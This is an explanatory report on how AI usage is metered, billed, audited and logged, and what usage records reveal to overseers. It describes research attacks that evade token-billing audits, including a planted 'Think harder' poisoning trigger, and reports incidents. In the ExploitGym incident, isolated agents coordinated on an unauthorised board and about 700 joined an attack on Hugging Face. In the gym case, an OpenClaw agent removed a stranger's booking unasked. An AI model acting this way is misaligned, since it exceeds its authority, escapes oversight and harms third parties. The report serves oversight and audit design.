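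Large models need more computing power than most people own, so many users of open-weight models rent it from cloud companies. Governments can therefore require identification at the cloud company as well. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report foreigners who train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. It hadn't issued a final rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind the reporting requirement. The order that called for the identity checks, which he had signed in 2021, remained in place, but without a final rule cloud companies had no duty to perform the checks.

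Such a rule wouldn't cover anyone who owns the necessary machines. It would also face the difficulty Anthropic had in June, because a cloud company can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them.

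## What does a usage meter count, and can the count be checked?

A provider charges for requests, so it counts every one, even if it knows only the customer's email address. Many organisations also keep their own count at a gateway, a server that all their requests to AI models pass through.

### From a request to a line on the bill

Suppose the furniture maker sets up a gateway and stores the provider's key there. Each employee and agent gets a "virtual key", which works only at the gateway. Mozilla.ai's *Gateway Overview* describes this arrangement, which lets administrators issue and revoke keys without exposing the provider's credentials.

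When the expense agent sends a request, the gateway checks its virtual key, tags the request with a user, a system and a project, and checks the remaining budget. If no budget is left, the gateway described in agentgateway's *Virtual keys* returns error 429, the standard web code for "too many requests". Otherwise it forwards the request to the provider, counts the text tokens used and deducts them from the budget, which refills periodically. It can also convert the count into dollars with a catalogue of model prices, as agentgateway's *Cost controls* explains. The gateway then stores a record of the request, which in LangWatch's gateway contains the count for each class of text token, the cost, the virtual key, the end user and any details that the calling software added.

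Budgets can apply at several levels. LiteLLM's *Multi-tenant architecture* puts keys under users, users under teams and teams under organisations, and blocks a request if any level above it is over budget. Priya's agent might therefore stop because a colleague had used up the finance team's budget. LangWatch also offers budgets that trigger a warning without blocking requests. These may be better for an agent that pays invoices in batches, since a block could stop it halfway through a batch.

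An agent can overspend its budget because the gateway checks the budget before the model answers, when the cost of the request isn't yet known. If the expense agent has $1 left and sends 50 requests at once, each costing 30 cents, a simple gateway may let them all through, for a total of $15. The gateway could prevent most of this overspending by reserving the estimated cost of each request before forwarding it.

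Some tags are more reliable than others. The gateway works out the user from the virtual key, so an agent can't change that tag without another key. If the agent's software writes the project name into the request, that tag is only a declaration, and an outdated setting could charge the work to a project that has ended.

The provider counts each request for its own bill. Gateways usually copy the number of text tokens from the usage figures the provider returns with each answer. A match between the gateway's total and the bill therefore shows that the gateway copied correctly, but is weak evidence that the provider counted correctly.

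### What each unit measures

| Unit | What it tracks well | What it tracks badly |
|---|---|---|
| Input text tokens | How much material people send to the model | Whether the material is confidential |
| Cached text tokens (repeated input that the provider can reuse, usually at a lower price) | Savings from repeated instructions | New work, since resending one file 50 times produces a large count |
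| Reasoning text tokens (working the model writes before its answer) | Computing effort | Whether the effort helped; the customer often can't read the working |
| Output text tokens | Length of the answers | Usefulness, since padding counts as much as content |
| Requests | How busy a system is | Size, since a one-line question and a 300-page contract each count as one |
| Tool calls | An agent's activity outside the model | Consequences, since reading a calendar and sending money each count as one |
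| Running time | Agents that somebody left on | Effort, since an agent waiting three hours for approval looks busy |
| Completed tasks | Value for money | Side effects along the way, and somebody has to define "completed" |

Bills for language models mostly use the first four. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separates them further into fresh input, cache reads, cache writes, reasoning and output. The classes can overlap, so a price list has to state how to charge for a text token that belongs to two of them.

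Reasoning tokens are often the largest class. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *CoIn* that they often outnumber answer tokens by more than ten to one. A one-sentence answer can therefore cost more than a page of text from a model that doesn't reason first.

### A $22 bill and three colleagues

Suppose the finance department uses 3 million input and 0.5 million output text tokens in a month. The provider charges $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. The input costs $12 and the output $10, so the bill is $22.

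Caching can change this considerably. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, calculate the expected cost of a request as:

expected cost = (input − cached) × input price + cached × cached price + output × output price

If 2 million of the 3 million input text tokens came from the cache at $0.40 per million, the bill would be $4 + $0.80 + $10, or $14.80. A customer who doesn't know the cached count can't tell whether $22 is correct or $7.20 too high.

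Now suppose there is no caching and three people share one key. Priya sends long contracts and gets short summaries, Tom asks many small questions, and Ana has the model write long reports. The provider sees one key and sends one bill. The first column of figures below shows what each person actually used, which nobody at the company can see.

| User | Actual use | Cost of actual use | Equal split | Split by requests |
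|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 2.4 million input, 0.1 million output, 20 requests | $11.60 | $7.33 | $2.20 |
| Tom | 0.5 million input, 0.1 million output, 160 requests | $4.00 | $7.33 | $17.60 |
| Ana | 0.1 million input, 0.3 million output, 20 requests | $6.40 | $7.34 | $2.20 |
| Total | 3 million input, 0.5 million output, 200 requests | $22.00 | $22.00 | $22.00 |

Every split adds up to $22, so checking the total can't show that Tom pays more than four times his share in the last column. Separate virtual keys would have recorded the real split.

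### Why recounting the text isn't enough

Customers can closely estimate the number of text tokens in what they sent if the provider publishes the software that splits the text. The output count is harder to check because the same text can be split in more than one way. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, give the example of a model that writes "Damascus" as two text tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus" and charge for four, and the customer would receive the same word.

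A provider would find it harder to overcharge by splitting text into extra tokens if it had to disclose the model's probabilities. Models often pick each text token from a shortlist of likely candidates, so a customer who saw the shortlists could object to a split that included an unlisted token. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest split that passes this check is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it quickly in every case. But a dishonest provider can still overcharge with a shorter one. With a small Llama model set to give varied answers, their simple method overcharged by up to 11.2% when the shortlist covered 99% of the probability, 1.8% at 95% and 0.28% at 90%.

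The proposed remedy is to charge by the character, since "Damascus" has eight letters however the provider splits it into tokens. The provider's computing cost would still depend on the number of tokens, so its profit would vary from answer to answer, but it could set the price per character to keep its average profit the same. Charging this way would remove the incentive to misreport how visible text was split, though a customer still couldn't count the characters in hidden reasoning.

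Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, propose an audit by a trusted third party that has access to the model's probabilities. For each answer, the auditor estimates how many text tokens the model would use on average to write that exact text, and subtracts the estimate from the reported number. The auditor then multiplies the difference by a chosen weight, adds 1, and multiplies a running score by the result. The score starts at 1, and the auditor flags the provider when it passes 20, a threshold that keeps the chance of flagging an honest provider below 5%. With a weight of 0.02, for example, an answer reported at five text tokens above the estimate multiplies the score by 1.1, and 32 such answers would take it from 1 to past 20. In their experiments, the audit caught dishonest providers within about 70 answers.

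Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, got around it by overstating the count for every tenth answer by 10,000 text tokens and understating the other nine by 41 each. Over 1,000 answers this added a net 963,100 text tokens, or 50.85%, without triggering the alarm. The score multiplies the differences instead of adding them, so many small understatements can cancel a few huge overstatements. The estimates also tended to be too high on the reasoning texts tested, which would let a dishonest provider overstate more without being detected. Artola Velasco and colleagues had proved the estimates correct on average under their own assumptions.

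### Reasoning that the customer never sees

*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) quotes documentation from OpenAI and Google confirming that both companies bill for reasoning as well as for the answer. OpenAI's documentation also says that the reasoning isn't visible through its API. In one example, a request used 2,624 reasoning text tokens, and the customer receives that count but can't check it against the text.

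CoIn, a method from Sun, Wang and colleagues, lets an auditor check a sample of the hidden reasoning. The provider splits the reasoning into blocks and uses software the auditor chose to convert the blocks and their text tokens into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then combines these lists into one short code using a hash tree, so a block changed later would no longer match the code. The auditor requests a few samples, checks that they match the code, and scores how closely they relate to the answer.

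The method detected up to 94.7% of cases on average when the provider added three times as much fake reasoning as real reasoning. When only 10% was fake, it detected 40.1%. Sun and colleagues argue that a provider has less to gain from such small amounts, but 10% of a large company's bill is still worth stealing. The part that compares a block with the answer also misjudged about 12% of honest samples, perhaps because real reasoning includes dead ends. If a full audit wrongly flags an honest provider, the provider must show the customer the reasoning it wanted to keep private.

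Another approach, PALACE, comes from the 2025 paper on predictive auditing. It trains a model to estimate how much reasoning a question and its answer should have needed, and flags bills far from the estimate.

Hoque and colleagues defeated both methods. CoIn can establish that the provider committed to certain blocks, but not that the model produced them while answering. The researchers added copies of genuine blocks, which seemed relevant to the answer, and inflated the count by 1,469% on average, enough to turn a $100 bill into $1,569. Rejecting exact duplicates barely helped. When they copied random blocks, adding a few text tokens to each copy reduced inflation only from 549.9% to 536.8%. PALACE learns from data the provider supplies, so the researchers planted the phrase "Think harder" in some of the training answers and gave those answers inflated counts. PALACE's estimates for later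 answers containing the phrase then rose by 247% on average.

In these attacks the provider supplies the evidence and can often run the audit privately until it finds evidence that passes. Choosing the scoring software only after the provider has committed to its blocks makes this harder. In one of Hoque and colleagues' tests, this change cut the share of invented blocks that passed from 73% to at most 28%.

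### An honest count of an inflated answer

A provider can also count every text token correctly and still overcharge by secretly telling the model to write more. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, tested five ways of doing this on four open-weight models. Each made answers at least ten times longer on average, and accuracy fell by only 1.88 percentage points overall. Some methods produced obviously repetitive text, but a judging model rated 97% of the answers from two of the methods as natural.

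The audit asks each question twice, once normally and once with an added instruction that encourages a long answer. The instruction makes an honest service's answer much longer, but adds little if the provider has already stretched the answer. With 20 questions, the audit detected 85.1% of cases, averaged over services that cheated on anything from none to all of their requests. False alarms averaged below 2% under each of three ordinary set-ups, but reached 7.3% for one model that had been told to be helpful.

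Chen and colleagues then tested 15 real services that resell access to GPT models, and flagged seven. They don't claim that this proves deliberate inflation. All four services offering GPT-4o mini passed, while seven of the ten offering GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.6 models failed. The newer models may respond less to a request for length than the models used to set the audit's thresholds. Running the same test on OpenAI's own service would help to distinguish this explanation from deliberate inflation.

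The evidence of billing problems is firmer for commercial gateways, companies that resell models from several providers. Lin and colleagues counted text tokens themselves, applied the published prices and compared the result with the charges at ten gateways. They found departures from the announced prices and cases where the gateway had substituted another model. Chen and colleagues cite audits that found billing deviations of up to 62.8%, which would be almost $14 on the $22 bill. Most of the other research shows what a dishonest company could do and isn't evidence that the large providers overcharge anyone.

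### Would a signed receipt settle it?

Du and colleagues built TokenProv, a prototype that relies on receipts rather than guesses. The customer signs a policy stating which models an agent may use and how much it may spend. Each request gets its own identifier, and when an intermediary passes the request to a provider, both companies sign a record of the handover. The auditor then matches every accepted request to exactly one receipt. This catches an intermediary that bills one genuine request twice and leaves out another. Checking receipts one by one would miss this, because every listed receipt looks valid.

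The version with signed receipts added 54 to 66 milliseconds to each request, which a person would hardly notice. A signature shows who reported a count, but to show that the count is true, the provider also has to run the metering in protected hardware or produce a mathematical proof of the computation. In a separate test with eight requests, producing the proofs only when somebody asked for an audit cut the delay from 1.20 seconds to 8.65 milliseconds.

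Protected hardware has to cover the model as well as the counter. Otherwise, Hoque and colleagues warn, a provider could feed padded reasoning into a trustworthy counter and get a valid receipt for text the model never generated while answering. Both solutions need the provider's cooperation, and few customers are large enough to insist on it. Without it, a customer can still cap the length of answers, recount visible text and compare what different providers charge for the same finished task. These steps limit the customer's losses but can't verify the count of hidden text.

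A small error in a usage count matters more for billing than for spotting a stolen key. Even a perfect count is a poor guide to how much harm an agent can do, which is a bigger problem for oversight than small errors.

### Two million harmless text tokens

Suppose an analyst at the furniture maker has a model summarise ten years of public planning documents. The job uses 1.98 million input and 20,000 output text tokens and costs $8.32 at the prices above. If the summary is bad, she deletes it. The same day, the payment agent reads a forged invoice and sends £60,000 to a fraudster in a transfer the bank can't reverse. That session uses 38,000 input and 2,000 output text tokens and costs 19 cents.

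The summary uses 50 times as many text tokens as the payment. An alarm set at one million tokens would lead a security officer to question the analyst but would miss the £60,000 payment. Lowering the threshold to 40,000 would catch the payment, but the alarm would also be triggered every time an employee uploaded a long report.

A quota on text tokens doesn't solve this either. If the payment agent normally runs 50 such sessions a day, it uses 2 million text tokens. Even a daily quota of 3 million, which seems fairly tight, leaves room for 25 more sessions, each of which could send money to the wrong account. Limits and approvals on the payments themselves would address the danger directly.

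Counting tool calls helps only if the company separates them by type, because an agent may look up 200 addresses for every payment it makes. To count completed payments, the company also needs the payment system's log, because the gateway in front of the model can record only that the model requested a payment.

### What sudden changes have revealed

Volume is much better at exposing stolen keys, because thieves tend to use them heavily. In February 2026, somebody used a Google Cloud key belonging to a three-person software company in Mexico. According to Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky-high AI costs for startup*, most of the charges came from two of Google's Gemini models, one of them for images. The company, which normally spent about $180 a month, was charged $82,314 in roughly two days. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026)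 calls this a 455-fold increase, but that compares two days with a month. Two days would normally cost about $12, so spending ran at nearly 7,000 times the usual rate.

One of the developers complained in Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* that Google lacked "basic guardrails for catastrophic usage anomalies". The complaint is reasonable, because if the thief spent at an even rate, a cap of ten times the company's normal daily spending would have stopped the requests after about two minutes and $60 in charges.

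An alert is weaker than a cap because someone has to read it in time. In *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer says that a key created in 2018, before Gemini existed, later gained access to it, and that attackers ran up the bill before anyone could react to the billing alerts.

Rate limits don't reliably cap spending either. In *Unexpected Gemini API Billing Spike*, another customer reports a $6,909 bill for about a month of use on a key made during a training session. Somebody had sent over a billion requests. Google's limits refused 99% of them, but the remaining ten million or so produced the whole bill. The customer wasn't using the key at all, so the refused requests could have exposed the theft much earlier if anyone had been watching them.

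All three accounts come from the customers, who wanted their charges cancelled. In the last case, Google's support staff replied that use generally counts as "valid usage" unless a direct error on Google's side caused it, even if the customer didn't intend it. The meter may well have been accurate, since it counts a thief's requests the same way as the customer's.

An agent stuck in a loop would probably cause a similar jump. Public accounts of such loops are harder to find than accounts of stolen keys, perhaps because a company has less reason to complain publicly when its own agent ran up the bill.

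Theft is harder to detect when the thief takes a little each day. Someone who takes $5 a day from a company that spends $2,000 a day adds 0.25% to its bill, which is well within normal variation. Separate virtual keys make the theft easier to see. If the stolen key belongs to an expense agent that normally costs $3 a day, spending on that key jumps to $8.

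## What can overseers learn from usage records?

A sudden rise in text token use can reveal a stolen key, but the payment agent used no more tokens in the session with the forged invoice than in a normal one. The furniture maker needs more detailed records to notice that £60,000 was going to the wrong account, or to work out afterwards how it got there.

### Counts, metadata and content

Usage counts are totals for a user, a system or a period. Metadata describes each request without its text: the time, the user, the agent, the model and the names of the tools it called. The most detailed records also include the instructions given to the model, the documents it read, its answers and the exact inputs it sent to each tool.

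| Level | What it shows of the £60,000 payment | Tasks it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Counts | 40,000 text tokens, costing 19 cents, on the payment agent's key | Knowing what is running; detecting sudden changes in volume |
| Metadata | The time, the employee the agent was acting for, and a call to the payment tool | Attribution; detecting unusual hours or tools; finding the credential to withdraw |
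| Content and actions | The forged invoice, the new account number and the order to pay | Detecting deception; investigating afterwards |

A person or program must act on the usage record in time to stop an agent. Metadata is usually enough for this, because it identifies the credential to revoke.

Metadata can also reveal nearly as much as content. An employer who sees that a clerk opened a health-advice assistant eleven times in one week can infer, without reading the questions, that the clerk probably has a health concern.

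The forged invoice appears only in the content, and there is far too much content for people to read. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) puts traffic on ChatGPT's consumer plans at about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025. A person reading one message every second, without sleeping, would need about 83 years to read one day's messages.

### Analysing conversations that nobody reads

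Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described how Anthropic has its own models do the reading. The system works in stages:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what task the user wanted done, leaving out private details.
2. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups answers whose numbers are close together. The grouping method, k-means, starts with a chosen number of centre points. It assigns each answer to the nearest point, moves each point to the average of its group, and repeats.
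3. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model looks at examples from each remaining group and writes a title and a summary, again without private details.
5. A model checks the summaries, and Clio removes any group whose summary still contains private information.

If several hundred people asked for help with parking fines, an analyst would see the size of the group and a label such as "dispute parking fines", but would not see anyone's letter to the council.

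To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a separate test on 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final groups. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so a million would cost roughly $490, and cost is not the obstacle. However, Anthropic was testing its own system, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that formal privacy guarantees are hard to apply to summaries written in ordinary language.

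The minimum group size protects people only if the other conversations in the group are genuine. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from this kind of summary, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum. An attacker could in principle reach that minimum by opening several accounts and writing 49 conversations similar to one the target has probably had. The later stages might still remove the private details, but they depend on a model's judgement.

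Anthropic also runs Clio to find misuse, without the minimum group size and final privacy check it otherwise applies. A small number of authorised staff can trace the results of these runs to individual accounts. In one run, Clio grouped conversations from many accounts that were all requesting search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were working together, and removed them. Comparing accounts this way could expose an operation that spreads its activity across many accounts to avoid notice.

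Anthropic has also used Clio to find errors in its other safety software, which had flagged harmless conversations about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures and often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text.

Clio is much less useful for rare events. It looks for patterns across many conversations, so it can miss a single case of extreme misuse. Tamkin and colleagues warn that it can't prove that a behaviour is absent. One forged invoice among thousands of genuine ones would probably end up in a group called "process supplier invoices".

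### What the companies have published

Chatterji and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations. Software removed identifying details, and models then sorted the messages into predefined categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Only 4.2% of messages concerned programming. To compare occupations, the researchers had to send their queries to an outside partner, which released only results covering at least 100 users. A set of 99 anaesthetists, for example, would have been grouped into a broader category such as "medical professionals".

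The study left out business plans, people who had opted out of having their messages used for training, users who said they were under 18, deleted conversations and banned accounts. Most of these exclusions have good privacy reasons. But without the banned accounts, the sample is poor evidence about misuse, and without business customers it can't show how companies use agents.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) comes closer to what an overseer of agents would want to know. It analyses 998,481 tool calls that customers' software made through Anthropic's public interface, and about 500,000 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Nearly half the tool calls were for software engineering. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. About 8,000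 of the actions in the sample (0.8%) seemed irreversible.

A Claude model made all these judgements. Anthropic checked them and found that the model sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the real share with a person involved is probably lower. Anthropic also couldn't tell real actions from simulated ones. The riskiest group of tool calls involved hiding code that steals access keys, and Anthropic believes many of these thefts were security tests. Anthropic can't reliably tell which requests from customers' own agents belong to the same session, so a provider may have the full text of a request and still not know what the agent did before or after it. A customer's gateway can record that sequence more reliably than the provider can, if the customer has tagged its requests by session.

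Anthropic can follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish because Claude Code is its own product. The typical turn, from when the agent starts working until it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between late September 2025 and early January 2026. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

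Anthropic interprets this as a shift in how people supervise, from approving every step to intervening when something goes wrong. The interpretation is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. Anthropic advises governments against requiring approval for each action, a rule that would also make the agent it sells less attractive.

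Two other studies use the same kind of data. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for conversations in which an AI might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Automated classifiers screened 1,499,397 interactions with Claude from one week in December 2025 and selected 110,233, or 7.35%, for closer analysis. This was only a first filter, so 7.35% is not the share of interactions in which someone was harmed. A more recent report from Anthropic covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, between October 2025 and April 2026.

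The companies chose the data, questions and exclusions in all of these studies, and outsiders can't rerun them. OpenAI published most of its classification instructions, along with their results on 100,000 messages from WildChat, a public collection whose users had agreed to share their conversations. Outsiders can therefore check how well the classifiers work on WildChat, but not whether 73% is right for ChatGPT. Results from one provider also don't necessarily apply to another. Chatterji and colleagues contrast their 4.2% for programming with an earlier study that found programming in 33% of work-related Claude conversations. They attribute the gap partly to different users, and the Claude figure also excludes conversations unrelated to work. An independent researcher with supervised access to both companies' data could measure how much each explanation contributes.

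### Who should watch, and who should keep the logs?

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) considers how much of this information to collect. It distinguishes real-time monitoring, in which software checks an agent's actions as they happen, from activity logs, which keep inputs and outputs for later. Monitoring doesn't require a stored log, just as a messaging app can delete an abusive message without saving the chat.

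Monitoring suits rules that software can check immediately, such as spending limits or a ban on certain tools. At the furniture maker, a rule that paused any payment over £10,000 to an unfamiliar account would have held the £60,000 transfer until somebody looked at it. Chan and colleagues suggest a similar pause when an agent does something with large effects, until the company running it confirms that the user approves. They compare this to a bank suspending an account over suspected fraud.

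Some problems are visible only when a monitor combines data from several agents. One agent that moves money quickly may be harmless, while thousands doing so at the same moment could overload a payment system. To detect this, a monitor needs a way to identify the agents involved.

Logs are better for finding problems that nobody wrote a rule for and problems that take a long time to show up. A hiring agent might put one group of applicants at a slight disadvantage that doesn't show in any single decision. An auditor would need years of decisions to find the pattern, so the logs may have to be kept after the agent is retired.

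Chan and colleagues would leave the logs with the company that runs the agent and the companies whose tools it uses. The running company's log is better for explaining the agent's behaviour, and a tool company's log is better for showing what the tool did. In the forged invoice example, the furniture maker's log would contain the invoice that the agent mistook for a real one, and the bank's log would contain the transfer.

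Chan and colleagues also propose limiting each reader of the logs to the minimum information that its legitimate purpose requires. A statistician might receive only totals, while an investigator might have to request one identified session and justify the request, perhaps to an independent adjudicator.

Chan and colleagues worry that usage records could be used for surveillance. If agents do much of what people now do for themselves, records of agents' activity will also show governments and companies what people are doing. The danger grows when overseers try to reach agents that users run on rented computers. The computing companies could check on those agents, but a handful of them dominate the market, so monitoring their customers would mean monitoring much of society. Banks and websites could instead refuse agents that don't come from approved companies, but that would pressure everyone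 to use those companies, however intrusive their logging. For these reasons, Chan and colleagues don't call for immediate adoption, and suggest starting with voluntary standards and with tools that could do serious harm, such as laboratory platforms that handle pathogens.

### What the law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 12 Record-keeping* (2024), will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records have to help identify risks and let the provider and the deployer monitor the system in use. The Act mostly leaves companies to decide which events serve those purposes. But systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features must at least record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

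Article 19, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26* gives nearly the same wording for deployers. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records financial law already requires.

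Six months could be too short for some disputes. An employer that judges six months appropriate for its hiring software could lawfully delete the evidence before a rejected applicant complains in the eighth month. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control. If the hiring software runs entirely on the supplier's computers, the employer may have no logs to keep, and the applicant would depend on the supplier.

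According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must cooperate with authorities and report risks and incidents to them. Article 21 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, lets an authority that gives its reasons demand access to the logs a provider controls.

No authority can have enforced these duties yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 at the earliest. It attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight. Verdict reports that the Commission's AI Office and national authorities have begun enforcing other parts of the Act. The rules it describes for providers of general-purpose models cover documentation, copyright, training content and, for the most advanced models, risk management, but don't include a general duty to store users' requests.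 Under separate powers, data protection authorities can demand logs that a company already keeps.

The furniture maker's payment agent probably isn't high-risk under the Act, so even after 2027, whether the £60,000 payment is logged would depend mostly on the company's own policy.

### What it costs to keep everything

If the company responded to the fraud by storing the full content of every request for seven years, the period it already uses for the expense agent's logs, it would have a record of which employees claimed for medical visits, who asked the company assistant how to word a grievance, and who needed help with simple arithmetic. A manager choosing people for redundancy might want to use these records. The company's inventory rules out using the expense agent to judge staff performance, but somebody could still use its logs to do so.

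The AI Act offers limited protection here. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but an ordinary AI office assistant usually isn't high-risk. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, applies more widely. It requires employers to have a lawful reason for collecting personal data, to tell people what they collect, and to keep it no longer than the purpose requires. Chan and colleagues point out that agent logs may count as personal data, for instance when an agent can open files that identify people.

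*The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) explains that conversation logs are hard to anonymise because a few unusual details can be enough to identify the writer, even after names are deleted. At a company with 900 staff, a question about caring for twins while on night shifts might point to one person. The paper recommends collecting less data and controlling who can read it.

A full log is also a target for thieves, because it collects contracts, customer details and passwords that were once scattered across hundreds of mailboxes. It may also contain working keys. The company could limit what a thief could take by keeping metadata for seven years but deleting content after a few weeks, except for actions that move money or change permissions. It would then still have the payment agent's session after the arithmetic questions had been deleted.

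Some customers avoid the risk at the provider by signing a zero-retention agreement, under which the provider doesn't keep their requests and answers after processing them. The terms vary, and Chan and colleagues note that Google's "no-logging" option at the time kept logs for 72 hours. Anthropic excludes certain trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements from Clio, even for safety investigations. A provider can still monitor these customers in real time if the contract allows, but it can't search past usage for a newly discovered form of misuse, so any later investigation depends on the customer's own logs. This is reasonable for a hospital that keeps good records, but another customer could use the same arrangement to hide misuse.

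### Can a log prove that it is complete?

An investigator who has the furniture maker's log also needs to know whether somebody altered it after the money disappeared. The usual protection is an append-only log, which accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change or delete old ones. An administrator with enough access may be able to bypass this restriction, so some systems add a mathematical check.

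The check uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. Changing one character of the text produces a different code. In a hash chain, software calculates each entry's code from the entry itself and the code before it:

code 12 = hash(entry 12, code 11)

Suppose the payment log has 50 entries on Friday, and the company sends code 50 to its auditor. On Monday a dishonest accountant changes the account number in entry 12. That changes code 12 and every code after it, so code 50 no longer matches the auditor's copy. If the auditor had no copy, the accountant could recalculate all the codes without being caught by this check. A digital signature on code 50 would make this harder, because the accountant would also need the company's signing key, but it wouldn't stop someone who holds the key.

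A hash tree makes checking faster by combining the codes in pairs, then the results in pairs, until one code remains. An auditor who has that final code needs about 20 other codes to confirm that a particular entry belongs to a log of a million. TensorTrail's vendor page, *EU AI Act Article 12*, advertises chains, trees and signatures as a way to meet the Act's logging rules, though Article 12 doesn't require any of them.

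A log that nobody can change seems to conflict with the duty to delete personal data. One solution is to store the content elsewhere and log only its hash, a code calculated from the content. The company can then delete the content later without changing the log. It should include a random number in the calculation and delete that number along with the content. Otherwise, somebody could recover a short text by hashing likely guesses and comparing the results with the log. After the deletion, investigators can't see the content either.

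These methods can show that nobody altered an entry after an outsider received the code, but they can't reveal an entry that the software never wrote. If the payment agent makes 51 payments and its software logs 50, the chain of 50 entries will still be intact. Numbering the entries doesn't help, because the software numbers only what it writes. The software could also record a false account number and sign it.

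To find a missing entry, an investigator has to compare the log with a record that someone else keeps. The bank statement would list 51 payments. If the company that runs an agent and the companies whose tools it uses all keep logs, a dishonest employee would have to falsify both sets. The comparison works less well for actions within the company. If an agent opens a confidential file on the furniture maker's own server, the only other record may be the server's log, and the same administrators may control both.

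## How do autonomous agents differ from passive equipment?

Equipment records depend on several assumptions, which are so safe for a printer that they usually go unwritten. Each machine has one entry, acts only when a logged-in person uses it, and keeps doing the job on its entry. Its meter gives a fair idea of its effect, and it can't obtain credentials or alter the record. A company that compares its payment log with the bank's makes this last assumption about its payment agent, since it is mainly guarding against a dishonest employee and doesn't expect the agent to interfere with the log. During 2026, AI agents broke every one of these assumptions, though most of the known cases arose inside AI companies that were training or testing their models.

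### One object, one entry

The furniture maker's inventory has one entry for its expense agent, but the company may run 30 instances of it on a busy morning. Some agents can also start other agents. The Indian Express' *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system* notes that assistants built with OpenClaw, a free program that lets an AI model carry out tasks for its user, can create sub-agents for specialised jobs.

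In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of exercises named ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep each one isolated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found one another and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it could remove non-public information from their report.

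The agents named themselves. One took the name PHASEONE10841 from its task, and a later agent with the same task chose a similar name to distinguish itself from the first. The investigators first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a joint project, and learned only on their third visit that it referred to an agent. An inventory would not have helped them, because the agents made up their names after they started running.

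OpenAI could still stop the agents without a list of them. About 95% of those in the attack ran on a single research model, so the company could shut down everything that used that model or closely related ones. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, staff reported this done by 23 July, then found one more version of the model in use and shut it down on 29 July. With an accurate inventory of model versions, they could probably have shut down that last version six days earlier.

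### A person at the controls

An agent may start work because a timer went off, an email arrived or another agent sent it a request. Even when a person starts it, it may do something that person never asked for.

In August, Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (2026) relayed an Australian Broadcasting Corporation report about a man named Andrew. He had asked his OpenClaw assistant, running on Anthropic's Claude, to get him into a morning gym class. The agent booked him in months further ahead than the gym allowed. When Andrew, who was fourth on the waiting list for another class, asked whether he could move up, the agent removed the person in first place, which moved him to third. (IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* reports that Andrew took first place, but the agent's own message, which Engadget quotes,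 puts him third.) When Andrew told the agent to undo the change, it replied that it couldn't.

An investigator could easily trace the cancellation to Andrew, who has the messages. But he had only asked a question, and nobody had told the agent to remove anyone. IBTimes UK lists three Australian offences that cover such conduct, and each requires proof that the person knew the access or the change was unauthorised. It reports no known charges.

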